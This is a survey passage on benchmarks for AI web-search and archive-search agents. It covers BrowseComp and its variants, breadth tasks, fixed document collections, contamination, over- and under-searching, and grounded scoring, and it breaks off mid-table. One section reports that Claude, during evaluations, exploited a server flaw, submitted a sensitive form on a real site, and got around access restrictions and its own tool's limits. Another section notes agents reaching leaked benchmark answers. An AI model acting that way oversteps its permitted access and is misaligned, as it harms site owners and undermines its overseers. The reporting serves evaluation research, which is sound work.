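Suppose a trainer picks a 1974 Dutch novel, *The Lamp at Westduin* (invented for this example), and looks up a few facts about it. The trainer might then ask, "A qualified vet wrote this 1970s novel about a lighthouse keeper, and its English translator later became mayor of a small town. What is its title?"

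A search for "1970s novel lighthouse keeper written by vet" would probably return famous lighthouse novels and the memoirs of famous vets. No page describes the book the way the question does. The library catalogue gives the year, 1974, but not the plot, the author's obituary is mostly about her practice in Friesland, and the local newspaper's profile of the mayor mentions his translations in half a sentence.

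Checking the candidates one by one doesn't help either. Suppose 50,000 novels came out in that decade and vets wrote one in 500 of them. Then 100 novels fit the clue about the author, but nobody has published a list of them. If one novel in 100 has a lighthouse keeper as its hero, about one book fits both clues, which is why the question has an answer.

An agent that starts with the mayor has a better chance, because a town has few mayors and local newspapers write about them. Once it has the right mayor, it can look up his translations in a catalogue, find the one of a book by a vet and check the plot. It can confirm a suggested title by reading about three pages.

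To check that each question was hard, the trainers confirmed that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), OpenAI's o1, and an early version of Deep Research (OpenAI's agent for long web searches) all failed to answer it. They also ran five Google searches and confirmed that the answer was not on the first page of results for any of them. They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes to answer.

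In OpenAI's first results, the released version of Deep Research solved about half of the questions, far more than any other model. The older models were certain to do badly because the trainers had removed the questions those models could answer, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well they searched for ordinary facts.

When a trainer writes a question backwards from its answer, the trainer knows that the novel fits the clues but not whether another novel also does, and an agent that finds a second valid answer is marked wrong. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in *BrowseComp-ZH*, a Chinese benchmark that they built in the same way. They had several AI agents answer 404 difficult questions, checked by hand whether any different answer also met the conditions, and discarded 115 questions (28%).

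Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026), in *HyperBrowseComp*, add a "fingerprint" to any question that isn't specific enough. A fingerprint is a detail that doesn't help the agent search but lets it confirm or rule out a candidate answer, such as the exact number of cat illustrations in a book. For the lighthouse novel, it could be the number of pages in the first edition.

### From half to nine in ten

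Agents have since come close to the maximum score on BrowseComp. The top four scores below come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from each model's *System Card* (2026), the test report that Anthropic publishes with the model.

| System | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
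| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% |
| Deep Research (2025) | about 50% |

Only 14 questions separate the first three models, a difference that chance could easily produce. The scores also come from different set-ups, because developers use their own search tools and token limits, and OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort setting. GPT-6 Astra misses about 108 questions. If some of those have a second valid answer, as many of the Chinese draft questions did, even a model that always gives a valid answer could score below 100%.

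Much of the progress comes from agents that search for longer and use the time better. Anthropic limited the total tokens Claude Opus 4.6 could use on each question and told the model the limit. When the model's working memory filled up, it summarized its work so far and continued. It finished most questions without reaching the limit, but raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens helped substantially on very hard ones.

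The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a higher limit, so a large budget doesn't help an agent that has no new approaches to try. At the same average token use, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, which shows that it also searched more efficiently.

Dividing the work among several agents also raised scores. When one agent with no search tools of its own assigned parts of the question to others, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83.7% to 86.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.0% to 82.1%.

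### Questions in other languages and other media

Zhou and colleagues explain that translating BrowseComp into Chinese would not have produced a good test of searching the Chinese web, because translated questions often sound unnatural or become simple keyword matches that a search engine answers at once. The Chinese web also has no close equivalents of the sources usually used for English searches, such as Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. Information is scattered across platforms such as Baidu Baike and Zhihu, names vary from site to site, and search engines often miss specialized pages.

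They therefore had ten annotators with advanced degrees write the questions in Chinese. In one question, the task is to identify a television drama whose second female lead entered show business in 1993, whose first female lead has a husband from Huzhou, and whose male lead appeared at the Spring Festival Gala "six years later". The reader has to work out the starting point of the six years, which a Chinese sentence can leave implicit.

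The annotators tried three sets of keywords on each of Baidu, Bing and Google, and made a question harder if the answer appeared on the first page of any results. They then spent ten minutes on each of one another's questions, using only search engines. This step removed 76 of the 480 draft questions, and a check for questions with more than one correct answer reduced the total to 289.

Deep Research did best of the more than 20 systems, with 42.9%, not far below its result on the English questions. Surprisingly, DeepSeek-R1 answered 23.2% of the questions correctly with no web access and only 7.6% with search turned on. Zhou and colleagues think the model handled the retrieved pages badly and let them override what it already knew. The two runs may have differed in other ways, because the researchers tested ordinary models and commercial search products by different procedures. Even so,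 DeepSeek-R1 could answer nearly a quarter of the questions without searching.

*HyperBrowseComp* is harder and uses more kinds of sources. It has 423 questions in 13 languages, and about 64% need something other than text, most often a video. One German question begins with a YouTuber showing a new map in a truck-driving game. The agent has to find the video, identify the real street that the map copies, notice the bank a few meters back, and look up in the bank's pay report for 2010 which division had the second-highest operating profit.

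Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, at 31.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 90.4% on BrowseComp, finished behind both Gemini models tested. Agents in two of the three set-ups had to stop after 25 steps, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 could use up to ten million tokens per question on BrowseComp. The tighter limit, rather than the videos and scanned documents, may explain some of the drop. Running the same agents on BrowseComp with a 25-step limit would show how much the limit matters.

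### One fact or five hundred

BrowseComp tests depth, because the agent must search through many steps to find a single fact. Many real requests need breadth instead, with a large number of facts that are each easy to find. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 such tasks built from real user requests, half in English and half in Chinese.

One task asks for every concert that Taylor Swift gave on tour from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 items. A person could look up any one of them in a minute. In a separate study of 100 of the tasks, people averaged 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per task.

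The main score counts a task as a success only if the whole table is right, which is a severe rule for long tables. An agent with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each item right would get a whole table of 2,665 items right only 7% of the time. Wong and colleagues therefore also report an item-level F1, calculated like Ask-F1 but over individual table cells.

| | Tables completely right | Item-level F1 |
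|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, one agent | 4.5% | 52.6% |
| OpenAI o3, several agents | 5.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 3.6% | 62.2% |
| One person working alone | 20.0% | 82.4% |

The human figures come from ten people who did two tasks each, so the 20% represents only four of twenty tables. They could take as long as they liked and use AI assistants. When several people checked one another's work, they got close to 100%.

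These models are from 2025, and current agents would probably do much better, but the way they failed is still informative. Their recall was well below their precision, so they mostly left items out instead of inventing them. The o3 team opened about 16 pages per task, while people needed 44. Wong and colleagues found that agents often split a request into too few searches, or gave up after a search returned nothing useful.

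Deciding when to stop is harder in a breadth task. An agent that has found the lighthouse novel can check it against the clues and finish, but an agent that has found 490 concerts can't tell whether its list is complete unless it finds out how many there should be. In the renewal task, the analyst has the same problem after learning of one promised discount, because a second account manager may have promised another.

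A single complete list can make a breadth task easy, as the official directory did for the law schools in West and Dragut's experiment. A test designer who wants to measure sustained searching should check that no such list exists. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) requires the agent to follow a long trail for many items at once. The agents tested succeeded on 2.39% of its tasks on average.

### What a high score shows

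An agent that does well on BrowseComp can write good queries, drop bad leads, keep going after many failures and recognize the right answer. Those skills matter in almost any research task. OpenAI compares the benchmark to programming competitions, which are a useful but incomplete measure of coding ability.

But a BrowseComp question always specifies what information is missing. In that style, the renewal task would become "What discount did an account manager promise this client by phone?", and an agent that would never have thought of a discount would know to look for one. The clues also effectively guarantee that the answer exists and is public, so the agent never has a good reason to stop without an answer or ask somebody, as it often would in ordinary work.

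Models with similar scores on BrowseComp, which tests web search, can score very differently on HiL-Bench, where agents have to notice gaps and ask about them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are about one point apart on BrowseComp, but they score 65.3 and 32.3 on the HiL-Bench leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6 is almost seven points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on BrowseComp and six points ahead of it on HiL-Bench. The HiL-Bench tasks involve code and databases, so other abilities also affect the comparison. Even so, a buyer would learn very little from these models' BrowseComp scores about which one would ask for missing information.

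### Pages that change

A question on the live web can become easier or harder after it is written. The newspaper might delete its profile of the mayor, leaving no practical way to find the answer. Or someone might publish an article about the novel that mentions the vet, the lighthouse and the translator, and a single search would then answer the question. With their five Google searches, the trainers checked only one day's results from one search engine.

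BrowseComp scores from different years therefore come from slightly different tests. Changes in the web might explain some of the rise from about 50% to 91.5%, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. Rerunning an old agent with the same search tool would measure their effect, if both were still available.

Question writers can reduce the risk that evidence on the web is lost, but they can't eliminate it. Aji and colleagues ban questions that depend on isolated posts by individual social media users, because such posts easily disappear. Their question writers also record the exact location of the evidence, such as a page number or a moment in a video, and the date they saw it. Testers can then check whether an agent failed because the evidence was gone. BrowseComp-Plus goes further by replacing the web with a fixed collection of documents.

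### Answers that leak

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data or in the pages it can search. Most benchmarks are at risk of contamination through training data, and those that use the live web are also at risk through search, because an agent looking for the answer may find the test itself.

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores after an improved check found more runs in which its models had reached benchmark materials:

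| | Runs found | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

Anthropic marked the single agents' affected answers wrong, but for the teams it blocked the leaks and ran the questions again. In the rerun, Claude Opus 4.6 still got 8 of its 11 questions right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 5 of 11. An agent that reaches a leaked answer could therefore often have solved the question without it, so the corrected single-agent scores are probably slightly too low.

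The corrections are tiny compared with the progress since 2025, but the largest, 0.71 points, is as big as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They also include only the leaks that the check recognized. For Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert questions, Anthropic blocked a list of sites, had a model flag suspicious runs and had people review them. A leaked answer in a run that the model didn't flag would have counted as correct.

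Blocking sites doesn't stop a model from recalling answers from its training. Aji and colleagues checked for this by giving their 500 draft questions to seven models without internet access. For 121 of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. The researchers removed 77 of these and kept the other 44, each of which only one model had answered, plausibly by a lucky guess.

A filter like this works only for the models that the researchers ran. BrowseComp's trainers used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones were trained on more recent text, which may include discussions of the benchmark. The remedy is to run every new model both with and without its search tools. The run without them is the third condition from the first section, in which the agent has no way to get the missing facts. If a model scores 90% with search and 40% without, the 50-point difference is a better measure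 of its searching than the 90% score.

Aji and colleagues also release their questions encoded, with a key for anyone who wants to use them. This keeps the questions out of text that AI companies collect automatically, but the researchers admit that it doesn't stop anyone from training on the test deliberately.

### Agents that affect real sites

Answering a BrowseComp question should require only reading, but an agent with a live connection can do more than read. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behavior by Claude:

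- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- getting around the limits of its own page-reading tool

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and the behavior much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

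The last two kinds are ways of getting information that is behind a barrier. BrowseComp rewards persistence, and its score can't distinguish an agent that patiently tries another source from one that gets into an archive without paying, because both return the title of the novel. A tester would have to read the record of the episode to tell them apart and mark the second one down.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute also no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That assessment concerns a test in which 9 of 43 runs affected real people and organizations.

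While the suspension lasts, Anthropic can't run BrowseComp on the open web itself. Its scores for new models would have to come from outside testers or a frozen copy of the web, and neither kind of score would be strictly comparable with the figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

A less drastic solution is a harness that lets the agent read pages but not send anything. This would have prevented the form submission, but it would also shut the agent out of many library catalogues, company registers and court archives, whose records appear only after a visitor fills in a search form. A tester could approve such forms site by site. That is manageable for 1,266 known questions, but much harder for tasks that depend on the real world, where nobody knows in advance which sites the agent will need.

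## Choosing what to read in a fixed collection

Testers can avoid most of the problems of the live web by giving agents a *fixed collection* of documents. Every agent then searches the same material, testers can repeat a run a year later, and no agent can submit a form to a real police department. Testers also know which documents matter, so when an agent gives a wrong answer, they can check the record to see whether it failed to find the right document or misread it.

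### Building BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp supplies questions and answers but not the pages that connect them. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked for a table of clues, web addresses and supporting passages. The model failed on 124 of the 1,266 questions. The researchers dropped another 137 because they couldn't download a page that o3 had cited.

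Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. For each clue, a student marked the passage that supported it, then judged whether the documents together were enough to answer the whole question. If they weren't, the student searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 passed.

The evidence for the question about the lighthouse novel would include the author's obituary, the newspaper profile of the mayor and a library record of the translation. The library record would also be a *gold document*, meaning one that contains the final answer.

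The collection also needs misleading near-matches, or finding the right documents would be too easy. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the researchers added up to 100 pages that Google returned for each. For example, a query about 1970s novels with lighthouse keepers would bring in pages about several wrong books. The final collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents and 76 near-matches per question.

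This procedure kept only the questions for which o3 could find usable evidence when told the answer, so it probably removed the hardest ones. Scores on BrowseComp-Plus therefore aren't comparable with scores on BrowseComp. The procedure may also have given a small advantage to o3, which was one of the agents tested.

### The search engine's share and the agent's share

Each agent had one tool, which returned the first 512 tokens of the five best-matching documents. Chen and colleagues ran this tool with two search engines. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural model that compares the query with each document by meaning.

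| Agent | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added 35 to 41 points, while replacing the search engine added 7 to 21. The agent mattered more across this range of models, but the two effects aren't additive, because a better search engine helped GPT-4.1 more than GPT-5, which could make up for poor results by searching again.

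In a separate full-information condition, the agent received all the labeled documents for a question. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% of questions correctly, so nearly all of its failures when searching came from not finding the evidence. Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% correctly. The gap between the two models widened from 10 points to 25 when they had to search with the better engine. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, although its instructions told it to use the search tool.

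The 512-token limit also hurt agents' performance. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) points out that the labels apply only to whole documents, which average about 5,200 words, so an agent can get credit for retrieving a document without having seen the passage it needed.

To check whether 100,000 documents were enough, Chen and colleagues added web pages to bring the total to 9.8 million. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the neural engine and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. The neural engine stayed ahead, but the researchers ran this check only with the two weakest agents.

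*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports the opposite experiment, which removed all the supporting documents from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and left the near-matches. Six models averaged a pass@4 of 26.1% from memory, with no tools, and 6.2% when they could search the stripped collection. More than half of the models' queries came from their own guesses rather than anything they had read. In the ordinary collection, they used supporting evidence less than a third of the time after retrieving it.

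The drop from 26.1% to 6.2% may look worse than it is. The pass rate counts an agent misled by a near-match the same as one that suspects the right title but declines to answer because it finds nothing to confirm it. A user might prefer the second agent's response to a guess.

### Continuing with a list or starting a new one

None of these scores shows whether an agent chose well between reading further down its results and searching again. Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, propose a way to score that choice. The agent has a set of ranked lists, each with a marker showing how far down it has read. At every step it does one of two things:

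- *Select*: read the next unread document in one of the existing lists, skipping any it has already seen in another.
- *Spawn*: create a new list, usually by issuing a new query, and read its first document.

Each step therefore produces exactly one reading. The document read at step t earns a reward rₜ, such as 1 if it is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The score for the whole search is

Σₜ w(t) rₜ

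where w(t) is the weight given to a find at step t. Several standard measures of search quality differ only in their weights and rewards:

- *Discounted cumulative gain* uses w(t) = 1 / log₂(t + 1), so later finds count for less. The reward usually grows with how relevant the document is.
- *Rank-biased precision* uses w(t) = (1 − ρ)ρᵗ⁻¹, where ρ is how likely the reader is to go on to the next document.
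- A *reading budget* of J documents uses a weight of 1 up to step J and 0 afterwards, so the score is the number of relevant documents found within the budget.

Suppose four documents in a company archive record past price changes for a client, and an agent may read four documents. Only the first and third of the top four results from its first query are relevant. If the agent reads down the list, it finds two relevant documents. If it issues a new query after its first miss, and the new list begins with two other relevant documents, it finds three. Another agent writes a better first query and finds relevant documents in its first two readings but none in its last two.

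| Agent | Relevant readings | Found within budget | Discounted cumulative gain | Rank-biased precision (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads one list | 1st, 3rd | 2 of 4 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| New query after the first miss | 1st, 3rd, 4th | 3 of 4 | 1.93 | 0.69 |
| Better first query, then nothing | 1st, 2nd | 2 of 4 | 1.63 | 0.75 |

The second agent is best by the first two measures, and the third is best by the last, which halves the value of a find at each step. An evaluator who needs every price change should use the budget, while one who expects a user to stop after two documents should use something closer to rank-biased precision.

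In this example, the budget equals the number of relevant documents, as in Huo and colleagues' main experiment. A fixed budget of 20 would be generous for a topic with three relevant documents and far too small for one with 300. The rule works for scoring, but the agent can't use it to decide when to stop because it can't know the number of relevant documents in advance.

### Comparing reading policies

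The marginal value theorem tells a forager when to leave a list. Huo and colleagues instead tested simple rules, which they call policies, on TREC Deep Learning 2019, a collection with human relevance judgments. GPT-4o-mini judged each document during the search, and GPT-5 wrote the new queries. They compared four policies:

- *One list*: read down a single list.
- *Batch*: write several queries at the start, then switch between their lists. A list that yields a relevant document moves to the front of the queue, and after a miss the agent tries the next list.
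- *Forward only*: write a new query after five irrelevant documents and never go back.
- *Bounded*: do the same up to a fixed number of queries, then return to the unfinished lists.

Each policy was tested with BM25, two neural search engines and a combination of all three. The best of the 16 runs used the batch policy with SPLADE, one of the neural engines, and clearly beat every run that used BM25 alone.

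In a second experiment, agents stopped after 20, 30 or 50 irrelevant documents in a row. The batch policy found the most with every search engine but also read more, because a relevant document in any list reset the count. The two policies that wrote queries along the way came in between, and reading one list was the least efficient. In this experiment, documents counted as relevant if GPT-4o-mini had judged them relevant, including any it judged wrongly.

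The batch policy probably won't succeed on questions like those in BrowseComp. An agent can think of several wordings for a simple query before reading anything, but it can't, for example, search for a mayor's translations until it knows who the mayor is.

The framework also assumes that every reading takes the same effort and that new queries take none. That suits a reader who spends their time judging documents. But in these experiments a large model wrote the queries and a small one judged the documents, so a new query may have taken more computation than several readings.

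### Rewarding an agent for what it finds

Because a labeled collection shows which documents a question needs, developers can also use the labels in training. The system in *Scent of Knowledge*, called InForage, is a small language model with 3 billion parameters that receives this reward:

R = β^max(0, T − 2) × (A + αC)

Here A is the score of the final answer, C is the share of the needed documents that the agent retrieved, and T is the number of steps. The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1. An agent needs at least two steps, one to search and one to answer, and each further step reduces the reward.

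If α = 0.5 and β = 0.9 (values invented for this example), an agent that retrieves three of four needed documents in four steps but answers wrongly still gets a reward of 0.81 × 0.375 = 0.30, so training reinforces a mostly good search. But an agent that retrieves all four documents in six steps and answers correctly gets 0.98, less than the 1.00 for an agent that guesses correctly after a single useless search. With constants like these, the penalty for long searches can outweigh the reward for finding evidence.

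The 20,000 training questions came from records of people browsing. Annotators made 500 of them by hand, following links from one claim to the next, and GPT-4o generated the rest. InForage averaged 41.0% on eight question sets, compared with 35.6% for the best version of Search-R1, another agent trained by reinforcement learning. It led by 15 points on the researchers' own test set, which came from the same process as its training data, but by an average of only about 4 points on the other seven.

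Removing the reward for finding documents lowered scores on every question set. Removing the penalty for extra steps also lowered scores, except on the researchers' own set, whose questions need the longest searches. A uniform penalty may therefore teach an agent to stop too early on hard questions.

### Searching a company's documents

Real company archives are confidential, so researchers have to imitate them. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) had language models write about 500,000 documents for an invented technology company, including chat messages, e-mails, support tickets and meeting transcripts. The researchers misfiled some documents and planted near-copies with altered facts. The 500 questions fall into ten types, including some that involve conflicting documents, some that require finding every relevant document, and some whose answers aren't in the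 archive.

Sun and colleagues compared BM25, a neural search engine and an agent that explored the folders with command-line tools. GPT-5.4 wrote the final answers in each case. BM25 got 68.8% of the answers right, the agent 60.6% and the neural engine 51.4%. On BrowseComp-Plus, the neural engine did better than BM25. They suspect that neural engines, which learn from public text, handle project code names and internal jargon poorly. The agent did best on questions that need every relevant document, retrieving 59.0% of those documents, compared with 46.5% for BM25.

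A collection of 500,000 documents is too large for people to check that a question has only one source, so Sun and colleagues treat their answer key as provisional. When a system retrieves a document that isn't in the key, three model judges decide whether it belongs there. The researchers save the corrections for a later release so that current scores stay comparable.

*SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller but more realistic archive of about 3,000 messages linked to code and documents. The messages come from people and coding agents who carried out real research projects and discussed them on Slack, a workplace chat program. People wrote or substantially rewrote about 70% of the messages. Of the 140 tasks, 58 ask for specific facts. Another 48 have no valid answer because the fact is missing, the premise is false, or the answer lies outside the dates given. To pass one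 of these 48, an agent must decline to answer and give the right reason.

| | Finding facts | Questions without a valid answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with AI tools allowed | 91% | 90% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.7% | 90.3% | 80.3% |
| Muse Wonder, in Muse Code | 81.0% | 62.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.8% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.1% | 54.2% | 60.5% |

The overall score also covers summaries and questions about people's behavior. Only three people took part, and the uncertainty range for their overall score is 77% to 92%, so Gemini 4 Argon may be as good as they are.

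Unanswerable questions are much harder in SlackBench than in EnterpriseRAG-Bench. GPT-5.4 got only 21.5% of them right in SlackBench but all 20 right in EnterpriseRAG-Bench. The model only has to recognize that the archive lacks the answer in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, while in SlackBench it often has to reject part of the question. For instance, when asked how a problem with one service had turned out, GPT-6.1 Sol replied that a workaround had solved it, and mentioned only at the end that this concerned a different service.

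Other agents searched too narrowly. When asked about the last meeting between two colleagues, an agent could find a meeting in one channel, check the messages around it, and miss a later meeting in another channel. Some treated a plan as proof that the work had been done. Others reported that nobody on the team had been unreliable because no message contained the word "unreliable".

An agent's score also depends on how it accesses the archive. Agents scored almost 8 points higher on average when they could open the exported messages as files than when they used search tools, though Claude Opus 5.5 gained only one point.

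### Searching too much and too little

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines *over-searching* as continuing to search when it no longer improves the result. The study tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Searching a frozen copy of Wikipedia raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions the models declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. It also doubled the average cost of a correct response. *SAAS* (2026) separately counts searches for facts the model could have given without searching and needless searches made after a useful one.

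Agents can keep searching even when they recognize that the results are useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) replaced search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions, and the seven agents it tested called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one question out of 284. When the harness made it answer, it got 114 right.

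Telling agents how many steps they had left mostly made the smaller ones answer at the last possible step. Doubling the number of steps allowed roughly doubled their searches when the source was failing, without improving their success. Agents reliably stopped in response to the evidence only when the harness forced an answer after five useless results. That rule raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success from 50.1% to 59.8%, partly because the questions concerned public facts that a model might remember. In a company archive, an agent forced to answer would mostly be guessing.

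The opposite failure, *under-searching*, is at least as common in some tests. *HALT* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model stopped before it had found all the evidence on 51%, 64% and 79% of questions in three datasets. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes simulated shops that try to steer the agent toward certain products. In the hardest version, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, and each time it had stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product that wasn't the best.

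The two failures probably have a common cause. An agent tends to stop when it has a plausible answer and continue when it doesn't, whether or not more searching would help. This would explain why it keeps searching when the results are useless but stops at the first page of decent products. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes a system designed to avoid stopping too soon by specifying, at the start of each research step, what evidence would be enough. For the shopping task, that might be the prices of all products that meet the requirements.

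### What a frozen collection loses

A fixed set of questions gets easier as models learn more. MiniMax M2.5 had a pass@4 of 44.5% on BrowseComp without tools. *LiveBrowseComp* introduces 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Every model scored below 2% on them without search, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. These questions will also get easier over time, so the benchmark has to be rebuilt regularly.

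A fixed collection can still represent change if its documents are dated. In *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), questions about the past must name a date or version, and answers about the present must follow the latest valid correction, which isn't always the last message to mention the figure. This tests whether an agent can tell old information from new, but not whether it notices that a page has changed since it last looked.

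A fixed collection also determines in advance where the agent can look. Almost every page in BrowseComp-Plus is there because it relates to one of the questions, so the agent never has to work out, for example, that town newspapers are a good place to look for information about mayors. Document quality can be a limit too. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that the documents in a frozen copy of Wikipedia were often not good enough and capped their agent's performance, so they built their own tool for searching the live web.

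The labels in BrowseComp-Plus are also incomplete. Nobody checked whether each near-match was useless, so an agent may rely on a good document and get no credit for finding it. *RIVO* (2026) describes an enlarged version with 30,206 more documents, including newly verified evidence. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

Finally, every question in BrowseComp-Plus has an answer, as in BrowseComp, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can recognize when an answer is missing. A tester could add this by removing the evidence for some questions, as in *LiveBrowseComp*, and giving credit to agents that report finding nothing. A small frozen collection suits this test better than the live web, where nobody can show that a fact is missing.

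## Scoring the result, its grounds and its cost

Suppose three agents prepare the renewal offer and all send the right price, €44. One asked the account manager about discounts, one guessed 12%, and one found the promised discount in an old chat message that the test designer had forgotten to delete. An *outcome measure*, which scores only the final result, gives all three full marks. A *process measure*, which scores how the agent worked, might require a message to the account manager. The agent that guessed would then fail, but so would the one that found the chat message, even though it had good evidence.

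Both mistakes happen. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 coding runs that passed their tests and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent, for example, blindly retried failed steps or never checked its fix. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. As for the other mistake, *Willful Disobedience* (2026) lists rules that agents broke in customer-service runs with perfect outcome scores. In 11 cases, the agent added amounts itself instead of calling the required calculator. One of those sums, $248 + $259 = $507, is correct, so whether the agent should lose points depends on why the company requires the calculator.

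Sahoo and colleagues merged at least five passing runs of each task into a branching map and compared every other run with it, so that agents would not lose points for taking different valid routes. But an agent still loses points for a good route that no other agent took, and a bad habit that all the models share becomes part of the map.

### Planting gaps in a graph of steps

Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026), in *EA-Bench*, try to score the result, its grounds and the effort separately. They draw each task as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram without loops in which arrows lead from each step to the steps that depend on it. In one task, the agent buys camping supplies. It reads the list of items needed and the e-mails in which friends promise to bring some of them, establishes what Sam finally promised, works out what is left to buy, and orders it. The graph shows that the order depends on Sam's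 promise, so the promise is a good fact to tamper with.

The researchers took 63 tasks from existing benchmarks and wrote versions in which facts were missing, irrelevant material was added, or statements conflicted, sometimes in combination. A model checked whether an agent could infer a missing fact from the remaining files and whether changing that fact would change the right decision. Experts then removed versions that no real user would plausibly write. Of 792 candidate conditions, 232 remained, consisting of the 63 complete tasks and 169 imperfect versions. The 63 tasks are split into 33 easier and 30 harder ones.

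A pass counts as grounded if the agent obtained the necessary facts from the files or the simulated user, and as *ungrounded* otherwise.

### The two efficiency gaps

Xu and colleagues measure effort by comparing each run with the least that the task requires:

- Request gap: Eᵢ = Q − I, where Q is the number of facts the agent requested from the user and I is the fewest that settle the answer.
- Call gap: Eₜ = A − (K + 1) if the agent has to ask for anything, and A − K if it doesn't. A is the number of tool calls, including messages to the user, and K is the number of required steps.

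The formula adds only one call for asking because an agent can request several facts in one message. The value of I can also be smaller than the number of withheld facts, for example when the client has cancelled and the discount no longer matters.

Suppose the renewal offer has six required steps: reading the price list, the client's record, the last invoice and the competitor's page, then writing the offer and sending it. One fact, the discount, is missing. The fewest possible calls are therefore seven. Here are four invented agents:

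| What the agent does | Tool calls | Facts requested | Call gap | Request gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the six steps and asks about the discount | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Grounded pass |
| Makes twelve calls, asks nothing, guesses 12% | 12 | 0 | +5 | −1 | Ungrounded pass |
| Asks for the discount and three facts from the folder in one message | 7 | 4 | 0 | +3 | Grounded pass |
| Skips a file, asks nothing, assumes 10% | 5 | 0 | −2 | −1 | Fail |

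A negative gap usually means the agent skipped something, not that it was efficient. Averaging can also hide errors, because an agent that requests three useless facts in one task and misses three useful ones in another has an average request gap of zero. Xu and colleagues therefore report positive and negative gaps separately.

Ask-F1 counts questions, but the request gap counts facts, so bundling questions into one message doesn't affect an agent's request gap. Bundling does improve the call gap, which seems right because one message interrupts the user once.

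However, the reference comes from someone who knows where every fact is, so an agent that searches old e-mails for the discount before asking will have a positive call gap, even if the search was sensible.

### What nine models did

On the easier tasks, accuracy fell by 5.3 to 24.5 percentage points, depending on the model, when the instructions were imperfect. Counting only grounded passes, it fell by 5.9 to 40.4 points. Of all the passes on imperfect versions, 22.7% were ungrounded. Here are six of the nine models on the 114 imperfect versions of the easier tasks:

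| Model | Passed | Passed with grounds | Share of passes that were ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
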